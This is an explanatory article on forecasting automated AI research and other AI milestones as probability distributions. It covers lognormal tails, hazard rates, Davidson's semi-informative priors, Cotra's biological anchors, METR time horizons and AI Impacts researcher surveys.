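# Forecasting automated AI research and other AI milestones as probability distributions

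## What a probability distribution over dates says

Forecasts of automated AI research are estimates of when AI systems will be able to do the work of the people who build them. Companies and governments follow these forecasts because such systems could help design their successors, which might sharply speed up progress. Forecasters usually give a probability distribution, assigning a probability to every possible arrival date and sometimes to the milestone never arriving.

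Such a distribution usually has an early peak and a long tail, meaning substantial probability on dates far later than the median. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), released in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, gives each author's distribution for when coding will be fully automated. Eli Lifland put a 50% chance on this happening by January 2030 and a 10% chance on it happening after October 2070, so neither date alone describes his view.

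### The milestones

Forecasters who disagree about the date are often predicting different events. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several things people mean by "timelines": the time until a system with particular capabilities exists, until AI changes something in the physical world, until AI has taken over AI research, and until human decisions can no longer alter the outcome.

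The AI Futures Project has defined a series of milestones that some outside forecasters also use. The earliest is the automated coder (AC), AI for which a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The choice is hypothetical, so a company can meet this test while still employing all its engineers. *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of April 2025, used the superhuman coder (SC), which the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes as similar but somewhat stronger. An SC would match the output of a company whose programmers were all as good as its best one, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies each.

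A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can do all of AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the threshold roughly where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without any AI. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work, so it could automate white-collar jobs in general. A superintelligence is more capable still, and in the group's simulation, the AI Futures Model, it exceeds the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional.

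Years can separate these milestones, so one person can forecast 2028 for AC and 2033 for TED-AI without contradiction. Programming is only part of AI research, which also takes research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. An automated coder would write experiments faster, but the company would still need computers to run them on and people to decide which ones were worth running. TED-AI is a higher bar still, since an AI could be an excellent researcher and still be poor at other tasks, such as interpreting images. In some runs of the AI Futures Model, superintelligence follows a SAR within months. In others, the acceleration dies down, and further progress toward superintelligence has to wait for more computing power.

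Many of these forecasts are also conditional. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Its earlier documentation implied that its forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some of the authors were assuming there would be none. A law that halted the training of frontier models in 2027 would leave a conditional forecast untested, because its condition would not have been met.

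### Mode, median and mean

Suppose a forecaster's distribution for the waiting time until some milestone is lognormal, with a median of 5 years and a sigma of 1. "Lognormal" means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, and sigma is the standard deviation of that logarithm. The bell curve is symmetric, and adding to a logarithm multiplies the original number, so the milestone is as likely to arrive within half the median time (2.5 years) as to take at least twice the median time (10 years).

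Two curves describe the distribution. The density curve gives the probability per year at each date, and the area under it between two dates is the chance that the milestone arrives between them. The cumulative curve gives the chance that the milestone has arrived by a given date, starting at 0 and rising towards 1.

The mode is the date at which the density curve peaks, here $5e^{-1}$, or 1.8 years. Only 16% of the probability comes before it. The twelve months around the mode are the most likely twelve-month period, but they hold only about 13% of the probability, so a forecaster who simply predicted arrival in that period would expect to be wrong about seven times in eight. The median is the date by which arrival is 50% likely, 5 years in this example. The mean is the average of all possible waiting times, weighted by probability. It is $5e^{1/2}$, or 8.2 years, and there is a 69% chance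 that the milestone arrives sooner. All three numbers correctly summarise the same forecast, though the mode and the mean are more than six years apart. Press coverage of *AI 2027* conflated the mode and the median.

Percentiles show how wide the distribution is. The 10th percentile is 1.4 years, which means the forecaster puts a 10% probability on the milestone arriving sooner than that. The 90th percentile is 18 years. The span between them is the 80% interval, and the forecaster gives the milestone a 1 in 5 chance of falling outside it. The interval starts 3.6 years before the median and ends 13 years after it.

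Real forecasts can be even more lopsided. For AC, Daniel Kokotajlo's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles in August 2026 were January 2027, November 2027 and April 2030. The wait from the day of publication roughly triples between the 10th and 50th percentiles and again between the 50th and 90th, so a lognormal would fit his forecast well. Lifland's dates were June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070. His wait grows about fourfold and then about thirteenfold, which no lognormal can match because its two factors are always equal.

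One contributor to the forum thread *What’s a good probability distribution family to use for AGI timelines?* called the lognormal a good first guess but said its tails are too small at both ends, and suggested alternatives including the heavier-tailed log-logistic distribution. The choice barely changes the middle of a forecast. A log-logistic with the same median and 80% interval as the example puts 1.9% of the probability beyond fifty years, compared with 1.1% for the lognormal, but this raises the mean from 8.2 years to 9.5. The mean depends heavily on the shape of the far tail, which is the part the forecaster knows least about.

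A forecast that gives any probability to "never" has no finite mean, because "never" doesn't correspond to a number of years, and counting it as infinitely long makes the average infinite. The forecast can still have a median, which is 5.7 years if "never" has a probability of 10% and the lognormal describes the other 90%. But that forecast has no 90th percentile, because the cumulative probability approaches 90% without reaching it.

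### When nothing happens

If 5 years pass without the milestone, a forecaster using the plain lognormal must drop the half of the distribution that lay in those years and scale up the rest so that it adds to 1 again. Statisticians call this conditioning on non-arrival. The new median is the point that originally had 75% of the probability before it, 9.8 years from the start. The median remaining wait is therefore still 4.8 years, and it rises to 6.0 years if 10 years pass without the milestone.

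The hazard rate explains the pattern. It is the chance that the milestone arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. The table compares the lognormal with a distribution that has the same initial median but a constant hazard rate of 13% a year.

| Quiet years so far | Lognormal: chance in the next year | Lognormal: median wait from then on | Lognormal: median counted from the start | Constant hazard: median wait from then on |
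|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5.0 years | 5.0 years | 5.0 years |
| 1 | 13% | 4.3 years | 5.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 2 | 15% | 4.3 years | 6.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 5 | 14% | 4.8 years | 9.8 years | 5.0 years |
| 10 | 12% | 6.0 years | 16.0 years | 5.0 years |
| 20 | 9% | 8.3 years | 28.3 years | 5.0 years |

The lognormal's hazard rate rises at first, so for a while each year without the milestone slightly shortens the median remaining wait. Later the rate falls, because a long wait is evidence that the problem is hard. With a constant hazard rate, the time already waited doesn't affect the remaining wait. Each year without the milestone pushes the median date back by exactly one year, and the most likely year is always the next one. A constant rate would suit a milestone that depends on a lucky discovery better than one that companies approach by steady accumulation.

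A forecaster's stated median can therefore move later even if their beliefs about how AI develops haven't changed. When critics complain that the date is always five years away, the forecaster may have updated correctly. But this does not show that the original forecast was right, since someone whose distribution was too early from the start would make a similar series of announcements. The median wait grows more if the distribution includes a chance that the milestone never arrives. If that chance starts at 10%, it rises to 31% after 10 years without the milestone, and the median wait grows to 12.5 years.

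The fact that a milestone hasn't arrived yet cannot move a forecaster's median date for it earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, so the change must have come from new evidence or a new interpretation of old evidence.

### Time horizon, effective compute and simulation

Several forecasts start from the time horizon, a measure that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the time humans typically take to complete tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise and gave AI models the same tasks. For each model METR then fits a curve on which success becomes rarer as the human time grows. From that curve METR (2026) derives the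 horizon at any success rate $p$:

$$p\text{-horizon} = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve; if $\beta$ is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A four-hour horizon refers to the amount of human labour the AI can replace, not to how long it can work alone, and the AI usually finishes much faster. The measurement is also rough. In a note on the measurement's limitations, METR (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The human times are probably too long as well, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, because the people it timed had much less context than professionals have in their daily jobs.

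Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a company trains its next model with four times the computation, and new algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result, effective compute has grown eightfold. A forecaster can then estimate how much effective compute a milestone needs and when a company will have it. The original AI Futures Model used the time horizon to do this. Its authors guessed which horizon an automated coder would have, extrapolated the trend, and read off the effective compute at which models would reach that horizon. The difficulty is that someone has to choose a measure of capability before anyone can say how much computation an algorithm saves. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges this, and adds that it is increasingly doubtful to treat training computation as one number that determines capability.

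A Monte Carlo simulation turns uncertain inputs into a distribution over dates. The computer draws a value for each input from a range chosen by the forecaster, calculates the arrival date, and repeats this many times. The resulting dates form the distribution. Lifland and colleagues offer a simple model that can be worked by hand. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady pace. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 when AC arrives. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. Halving the doubling time brings AC forward by 11 months, while doubling it delays AC by 21 months. An error of the same factor shifts the date more when it delays AC, which is one reason such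 simulations produce an early peak and a long tail.

Simulation also makes conditioning simple, because the forecaster only has to discard the runs that conflict with what has happened. In November 2026, after METR estimated how much AI was already accelerating progress at Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of the AI Futures Model that matched the estimate. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based distributions had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by then. When so few runs remain, either something unlikely has happened or the model was wrong, and the forecaster cannot tell which from the remaining runs.

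### Uncertainty about the world, the model and the milestone

Even a correct model has inputs that nobody can know in advance, such as how fast chip production will grow or whether investors will keep paying for it. The ranges in a Monte Carlo simulation represent this uncertainty about the world.

The equations may be wrong, however, and running the model more times does not correct them. Forecasters therefore adjust the model's distribution by hand for what it leaves out, and call the result an all-things-considered forecast. In August 2026 the model with Brendan Halstead's inputs gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and published 60% and 80%. Lifland had earlier moved his median for SC to 2030 when the *AI 2027* model gave December 2028, and he later judged that 2030 looked more accurate. Such corrections rest on judgement,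 and people dispute whether judgement can justify a precise distribution.

Uncertainty about the definition is easier to overlook. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists as one of the "huge weaknesses" of its older method that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that a finite horizon must be enough, since an AI need only outdo what one human could achieve in a lifetime. Horizons also depend on the kind of task, so a forecast of "a one-month horizon" is incomplete unless it names the tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% horizon on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check at around 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks. On randomly selected tasks inside AI companies, the horizon appears to be two or three times shorter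 than METR's, which implies a gap of 40 to 60 times between the two kinds of work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that horizons on real work inside those companies are far shorter than the benchmark suggests, and that the gap is widening. The Redwood article reports no rapid growth in the gap.

People can even disagree about whether a milestone has already passed. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a threshold that Anthropic set for itself, the point where its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 the company said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. METR then spent 11 weeks examining internal data and estimated that, as of October, Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible.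 Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded that the threshold appeared to have been passed. But METR attributed only about 80% of the speed-up to AI, and Lifland and colleagues calculate that the part caused by AI is a factor of 1.7. On METR's central estimate, Anthropic had therefore reached the threshold if the whole speed-up counts, but not if only the part caused by AI does.

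## Open Philanthropy's reports of 2020 and 2021

Two researchers at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on the risks of AI, developed methods that forecasters still use. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report estimates how much computation a powerful AI would need and when someone could afford it. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used much less information: how long people had been trying to build such an AI, how much effort they had put in, and that they had not yet succeeded.

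Davidson's milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Cotra's is transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Both milestones are more demanding than an automated coder.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Davidson began with Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. The rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown probability of success, $p$, and that before any trials, all values of $p$ between 0 and 1 are equally plausible. After $n$ failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is $1/(n+2)$. This is the fraction of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real trials.

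AI research became a field at a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, so 64 years had passed without AGI by 2020. Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/66 for the next year. The chance of 16 more years without AGI is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, or 65/81, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

Davidson rejected this figure because the rule implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. The result also depends on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. With a trial every two years, the ten-year figure falls to 83%, and with a trial every month it rises to 99%.

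### A first-trial probability of 1/300

Davidson kept Laplace's way of learning from failure and changed the starting point. In his framework the forecaster chooses the chance of success on the first trial, $1/N$, and a number of "virtual successes", $v$, which controls how quickly failures change the estimate. After $n$ failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

$$\frac{1}{N + n/v}$$

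Laplace's rule is the case where $N$ is 2 and $v$ is 1. Davidson also kept $v$ at 1 for most of his calculations, but he chose a far larger $N$ by comparing AGI with other goals people have pursued. He listed 11 major advances in science and technology, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out projects that failed, he took a 25% chance of success within 100 years as a conservative estimate for AGI, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. Notable mathematical conjectures, which he considered the least informative comparison, have about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any year. He called all these arguments "fairly weak" and favoured a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

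With 1/300, the 64 failed years reduce the yearly chance to 1/364. The chance of no success in the next $m$ years is 363/364 × 364/365 × …, and the terms in the middle cancel to leave

$$\frac{363}{363+m}$$

The chance that AGI does not arrive within 16 years is 95.8%, so it has about a 4% chance of arriving by the end of 2036. The table compares this forecast with that of someone certain that the yearly chance is 1/364.

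| | Yearly chance known to be 1/364 | Yearly chance uncertain, 1/364 on average |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival within 16 years | 4.3% | 4.2% |
| Median wait | 252 years | 363 years |
| 90th percentile | 837 years | 3,267 years |
| Mean wait | 364 years | infinite |

The two forecasts agree about the near future but differ greatly about the far future. Someone who doesn't know $p$ averages over worlds where AGI is easy and worlds where it is hard. If AGI is easy, it will probably arrive early, so a long run of failures makes the hard worlds more likely. The yearly chance of AGI therefore keeps falling, and each further year without AGI makes the median date two years later, rather than one year later as under a constant hazard rate.

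The resulting curve is a beta-geometric distribution. If $p$ were known and the same for every trial, the number of trials until success would follow a geometric distribution. Davidson described his uncertainty about $p$ with a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, and averaged the geometric distribution over it. The chance that AGI has not arrived after $m$ years shrinks only in proportion to $1/m$ when $m$ is large. The mean wait is the sum of those chances over all future years, and it is infinite because the sum grows without limit, even though AGI is certain to arrive eventually in the model.

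In this example, the failures up to 2020 lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, so most of the forecast's pessimism comes from the initial estimate. Counting only the years since 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, gives 4.8% by 2036, slightly more than the 4.2% from counting since 1956.

### Trials measured in effort

A calendar year may be a poor unit for a trial, since far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. Researcher-years in American research as a whole had grown by about 4.3% a year, and he assumed that his 1/300 figure applied to a field growing at this typical pace. AI research was growing by about 11% a year, so it went through more trials per year than a typical field. This raised his estimate for 2036 from 4% to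 8%.

He also tried a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone had used to develop an AI system. Since 1956, the price of computation had fallen by a factor of $10^{11}$, and spending on the largest system had risen from a notional $1 to the $4.6 million that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost to train. Together, these changes increased the largest amount of computation by nearly 18 orders of magnitude. He expected a further increase of 3.3 to 6.3 orders of magnitude by 2036, depending on whether the largest training run cost $100 million or $100 billion.

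The same formula applies whatever the unit. If the median requirement at the start was $M$ units of effort, and $n$ units have failed, the chance of success in the next $m$ units is

$$\frac{m}{M+n+m}$$

In calendar years this is 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4%. To choose $M$ for computation, Davidson assumed that one doubling of researcher-years was equivalent to about five doublings of computation, which implies a starting median of roughly 26 orders of magnitude. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 7% with the lower spending and 13% with the higher. These figures are higher than the 4% for calendar years because computation had already covered 18 of those 26 orders of magnitude, whereas only 64 of the 299 years had passed. When he averaged in other versions, some of which started counting much later and so included fewer failures, his estimate for this type of trial rose to 15%.

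Measuring effort also puts more probability on very late dates, because effort cannot keep growing at this pace. If the number of AI researchers grows by 13% a year until 2100 and then stays constant, each 1% increase in total work after that takes longer than the last. Under this assumption, 28% of the probability falls more than 1.2 million years after the start of research, compared with about 0.025% when trials are calendar years.

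### Davidson's estimate and its critics

Davidson's final forecast initially gave equal weight to versions based on calendar years, researcher-years and computation, and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusted the weights according to the probability each version had given to AGI before 2020. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Other inputs he judged plausible gave chances from 1% to 18% for 2036.

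Assuming AGI had not arrived by 2025, Davidson's central estimate for 2036 fell to 4.6%. This is the framework's current estimate, since nothing that meets his definition appeared by then. It is much lower than forecasts now based on the capabilities of AI systems, but Davidson deliberately excluded evidence about those capabilities and offered his result as a starting point for people to update.

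A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the report, objected that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial", so assigning it a probability is useless. Davidson answered that the trials are only a convenient way to build a distribution over the total effort required. He also tested a version in which several steps had to succeed in sequence. This version made AGI much less likely in the early years, but after about 50 years its yearly probability was within a factor of two of the original's, provided both had the same chance of success in the first century. This addresses the objection about trials, but the forecast still depends on the comparisons used to arrive at 1/300.

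Those comparisons apply to more than AI. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out that the same prior should work for mind reading or for medicine that extends lives faster than people age. Davidson used a similar argument to limit his own estimate. If researchers were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020, and we should expect fewer than 0.5 to be developed per decade, the first-trial probability should be below 1/100. He put little trust in the exact numbers because it is hard to say which technologies belong on the list.

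### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra's report used the kind of evidence that Davidson left out. She asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with the methods of 2020, and treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible. Nobody knows which biological process AI training most resembles, so she used six comparisons, or anchors. The table gives her medians and weights as reported in *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The medians are in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

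| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network with the brain's processing power, needing 1 second to 17 minutes of experience per lesson | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
| Genome | The brain's processing power, with as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
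| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days per lesson | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years per lesson | $10^{37}$ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |
| None of these | All the anchors are much too low | – | 10% |

Cotra called this "lesson" the effective horizon length, the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change made the AI better or worse. She considered it the largest source of uncertainty in her report. It differs from METR's time horizon.

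The weighted combination is called a mixture. To draw a value from it, a computer picks one of the anchors according to the weights and then an amount of computation from that anchor's distribution. The mixture is wide because it includes both the uncertainty within each anchor and the differences between anchors. The medians of the lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart.

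### From computation to years

To turn the mixture into dates, Cotra projected how much computation a developer could afford each year and how far better algorithms would reduce the requirement. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is roughly the share of the mixture that is within reach by then. If $x(t)$ is the number of orders of magnitude within reach at time $t$, and $g$ is the mixture's density over orders of magnitude, the density over dates is

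$$f(t) = g(x(t))\,x'(t)$$

The probability per year therefore depends on how quickly $x$ grows as well as on the anchors. Cotra assumed that, from 2025, spending would double every two years, the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years. If that last halving takes two and a half years, effective computation doubles 1.3 times a year and grows tenfold every 2.6 years.

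A rough calculation shows where Cotra's median came from. Training GPT-3 took $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which is 11 orders of magnitude below the middle of the medium-horizon anchor. At 2.6 years per order of magnitude, closing that gap would take 28 years from 2020, until 2048. The full model allowed for faster growth before 2025 and slower growth later, and its median was 2052. Cotra rounded this to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

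She did not expect the growth to last, because spending could not exceed 1% of the largest country's GDP and the price of computation would level off after falling by six orders of magnitude. Each order of magnitude takes 4.2 years if spending stops growing, and 8.3 years if prices also stop falling and only algorithms improve. The medium-horizon and long-horizon anchors are 2.5 orders of magnitude apart, which corresponds to 6.5 years at the original pace, about 10 years without spending growth and 21 years with algorithms alone. The same uncertainty about computation therefore covers more years once growth has slowed. Slower compute growth is still a reason to expect a lower yearly chance of reaching a milestone, and Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) expected a slowdown to begin in about four years.

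Cotra's distribution gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The probability grows by about 2 percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050, and by 0.6 a year over the next half-century. Growth slows partly because less probability is left to assign after 2050, but the hazard rate (the chance of arrival in a given year if it hasn't happened already) also falls, from an average of about 2.8% a year to 1.8%. Cotra thought the model's probabilities were too high in the near term, because it left out unforeseen obstacles such as regulation, and too low in the long term, because researchers would probably find other routes to transformative AI.

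### Whether the brain is a useful guide

Even an anchor that sounds concrete depends heavily on judgement. Davidson multiplied an estimate of the brain's speed by the number of seconds in 30 years and got $10^{24}$ FLOP for a human lifetime. Cotra's lifetime anchor has a median 10,000 times higher, partly because things people build are usually less efficient than their counterparts in nature, and partly because a low figure would imply that existing AI systems already had a substantial chance of being transformative. At the pace of progress she assumed, closing a gap of that size would take about ten years.

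The brain may also be efficient in ways that a computer doesn't need to be. An animal can only get more experience by living longer or taking in information faster, whereas a developer can add data to a training run much more easily. A commenter on Cotra's later update argued that a network much smaller than the brain might therefore match it, if trained on enough data. Another replied that training a smaller network for longer requires about the same total computation, so the estimate might not change much.

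Some readers treat the evolution anchor, which is meant to be generous, as an upper limit. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* disputes this because the figure counts the computation in animals' nervous systems but omits the computation needed to simulate the world they evolved in. The objection weakens the case for a firm upper limit but affects the median less, since the median lies well below that anchor. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard and still found the method useful for bounding the date. Later models, such as the AI Futures Model, kept the idea of effective compute but used benchmark trends instead of comparisons with the brain.

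Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding writer on AI risk, objected to the whole approach. He expected a new way of building AI to make the calculations irrelevant, and thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, people would find a new one first. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, concludes that this has not happened and that progress has mostly followed computation, as Cotra assumed. It also concludes that Yudkowsky was right that her dates were too late. Removing every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's estimates.

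### The revision of 2022

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her median was now 2040. In 2020 it had been 2050, and she had given only a 15% chance by 2036.

The most important reason was a change in the milestone. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* explains that she had originally pictured an AI that could do almost any remote job, especially scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most AI research, which would speed up progress many times over. If human researchers would need ten years to develop an AI scientist, an AI that made them ten times faster would cut this to one year. Coding also seemed easier than most science to learn from quick feedback, which made the short-horizon anchor more plausible. Part of the revision corrected an error. She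 had underestimated how much computation a dollar could buy in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, equivalent to about two and a half years of progress at her assumed pace.

Cotra's new probabilities imply a hazard rate of about 6% a year between 2036 and 2040 and 2% in the 2040s. She explained that the probability rises slowly at later dates because she would go back to "simple priors" if the models behind her early forecast turned out to be wrong. As in Davidson's framework, she would update on failure, but here the failures count against whole theories of AI progress. The exact curve deserves less weight, since Cotra had warned that her numbers were volatile. She gave about 10% by 2026 and 15% by 2030, which a commenter noticed creates an odd dip in the yearly probability in the late 2020s, just before a steep rise.

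### The error in algorithmic progress

According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's assumptions about spending and prices were fairly accurate, and most of the error in her original date came from her assumption about algorithmic progress. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two to three years because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, while nobody could yet do so for transformative AI. Her assumption amounts to an improvement of about 30% a year, whereas Epoch AI later estimated 200% a year for frontier models. Algorithms improve more slowly on an old, easy task such as image classification, where researchers have already made the simplest gains.

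With growth in computation included, Epoch AI's figures mean that effective compute grew 10.7-fold each year, slightly more than an order of magnitude. At that rate, it takes about 11 years to cover the 11 orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and the middle of the medium-horizon anchor. That puts the date at 2031, compared with 2048 under Cotra's assumptions. John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into a successor model that Davidson published in 2023 and got 2030. Faster growth also narrows the whole distribution, because covering the 13 orders of magnitude between the lifetime and evolution anchors takes less than 13 years instead of 33.

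Davidson's 2021 report also underestimated growth. Computation alone grew 3.6-fold a year on Epoch AI's figures, and at that rate the increase in his lower scenario for 2036 would take only six years from 2020. In his framework, faster growth means more chances of success before 2036, but it also means more failures so far, which lower the estimated chance of success on each later attempt.

Cotra had said she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her distribution did not reflect this, because she used a wide range for the computation required but a single trend for algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised the model for this and called it overconfident. If she had given the faster growth a 20% chance, with a median of 2031 in that case, and kept her original forecast for the other 80%, the probability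 of transformative AI by 2031 would have risen from 10% to about 18%, with no change to the anchors.

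## Expert surveys, expert panels and Metaculus

Surveys and forecasting platforms can produce a distribution without a model of AI progress. The organisers ask many people for a few dates or probabilities, turn each person's answers into a curve, and combine the curves. The result depends heavily on how they ask the questions and combine the curves. In the largest survey of AI researchers, two descriptions of nearly the same milestone led to median dates 69 years apart.

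### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has four times surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the answers of 352 researchers, 21% of those contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covered the 2022 survey and the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents.

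The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, even if nobody chose to use the machines, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The milestone is more demanding than TED-AI because it includes physical work.

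Half the respondents received fixed probabilities and gave the number of years until the chance of arrival reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half received fixed years and gave the chance of arrival within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person therefore supplied three points on a cumulative probability curve.

The researchers then fitted a gamma distribution, one of a family of lopsided curves with adjustable shape and scale, to each person's three points. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data, gives the median answers in the fixed-probabilities format as 5, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 that reaches 50% at 20 years also reaches 10% at 4.9 years and 90% at 53 years, so it would fit someone with those answers well.

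A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot match every set of three points. One respondent thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points, and the combined forecast barely changed.

Grace and colleagues combined the curves by averaging respondents' probabilities at each date. The combined 2023 forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of being feasible by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. It did not reach 80% until 2110, 87 years after the survey. The gamma curve in the example above reaches 80% after 39 years. Its hazard rate rises towards about 6% a year, so it has no long tail. Much of the combined forecast's long tail comes from averaging respondents who disagree.

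AI Impacts published its fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the group emailed 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them, after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The median for high-level machine intelligence was 2042.

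| Survey | Respondents | 50% date: every task | 50% date: every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The newest answers were more than 18 months old when they were published, so they cannot reflect events in 2025 or 2026. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from.

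The 2023 survey's low response rate, 15%, could also have distorted its results. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers unconcerned about AI risk had ignored the invitation. Grace and colleagues paid participants and revealed little about the subject beforehand. They found that most groups responded at similar rates, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. This makes a large bias less likely, but nobody knows how the other 85% would have answered.

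### The gap between 2047 and 2116

The table's last column comes from a question about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 the median date for occupations was 69 years later than the median date for tasks. These answers are hard to reconcile, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation, or be close to it.

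Different respondents answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't show that anyone contradicted themselves. The questions also differed in more than the definition. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. This may have made them think about the occupations that are hardest to automate. Only the question about tasks included the instruction to assume no major disruption to science. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap.

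In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi found it hard to imagine the world these answers imply, in which machines are better than people at everything, including AI research, for two human generations before they can fill every job. Asked about the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, the median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the median respondent put the chance of AI being vastly better than humans in all professions at only 10% two years after high-level machine intelligence, and 60% after thirty years.

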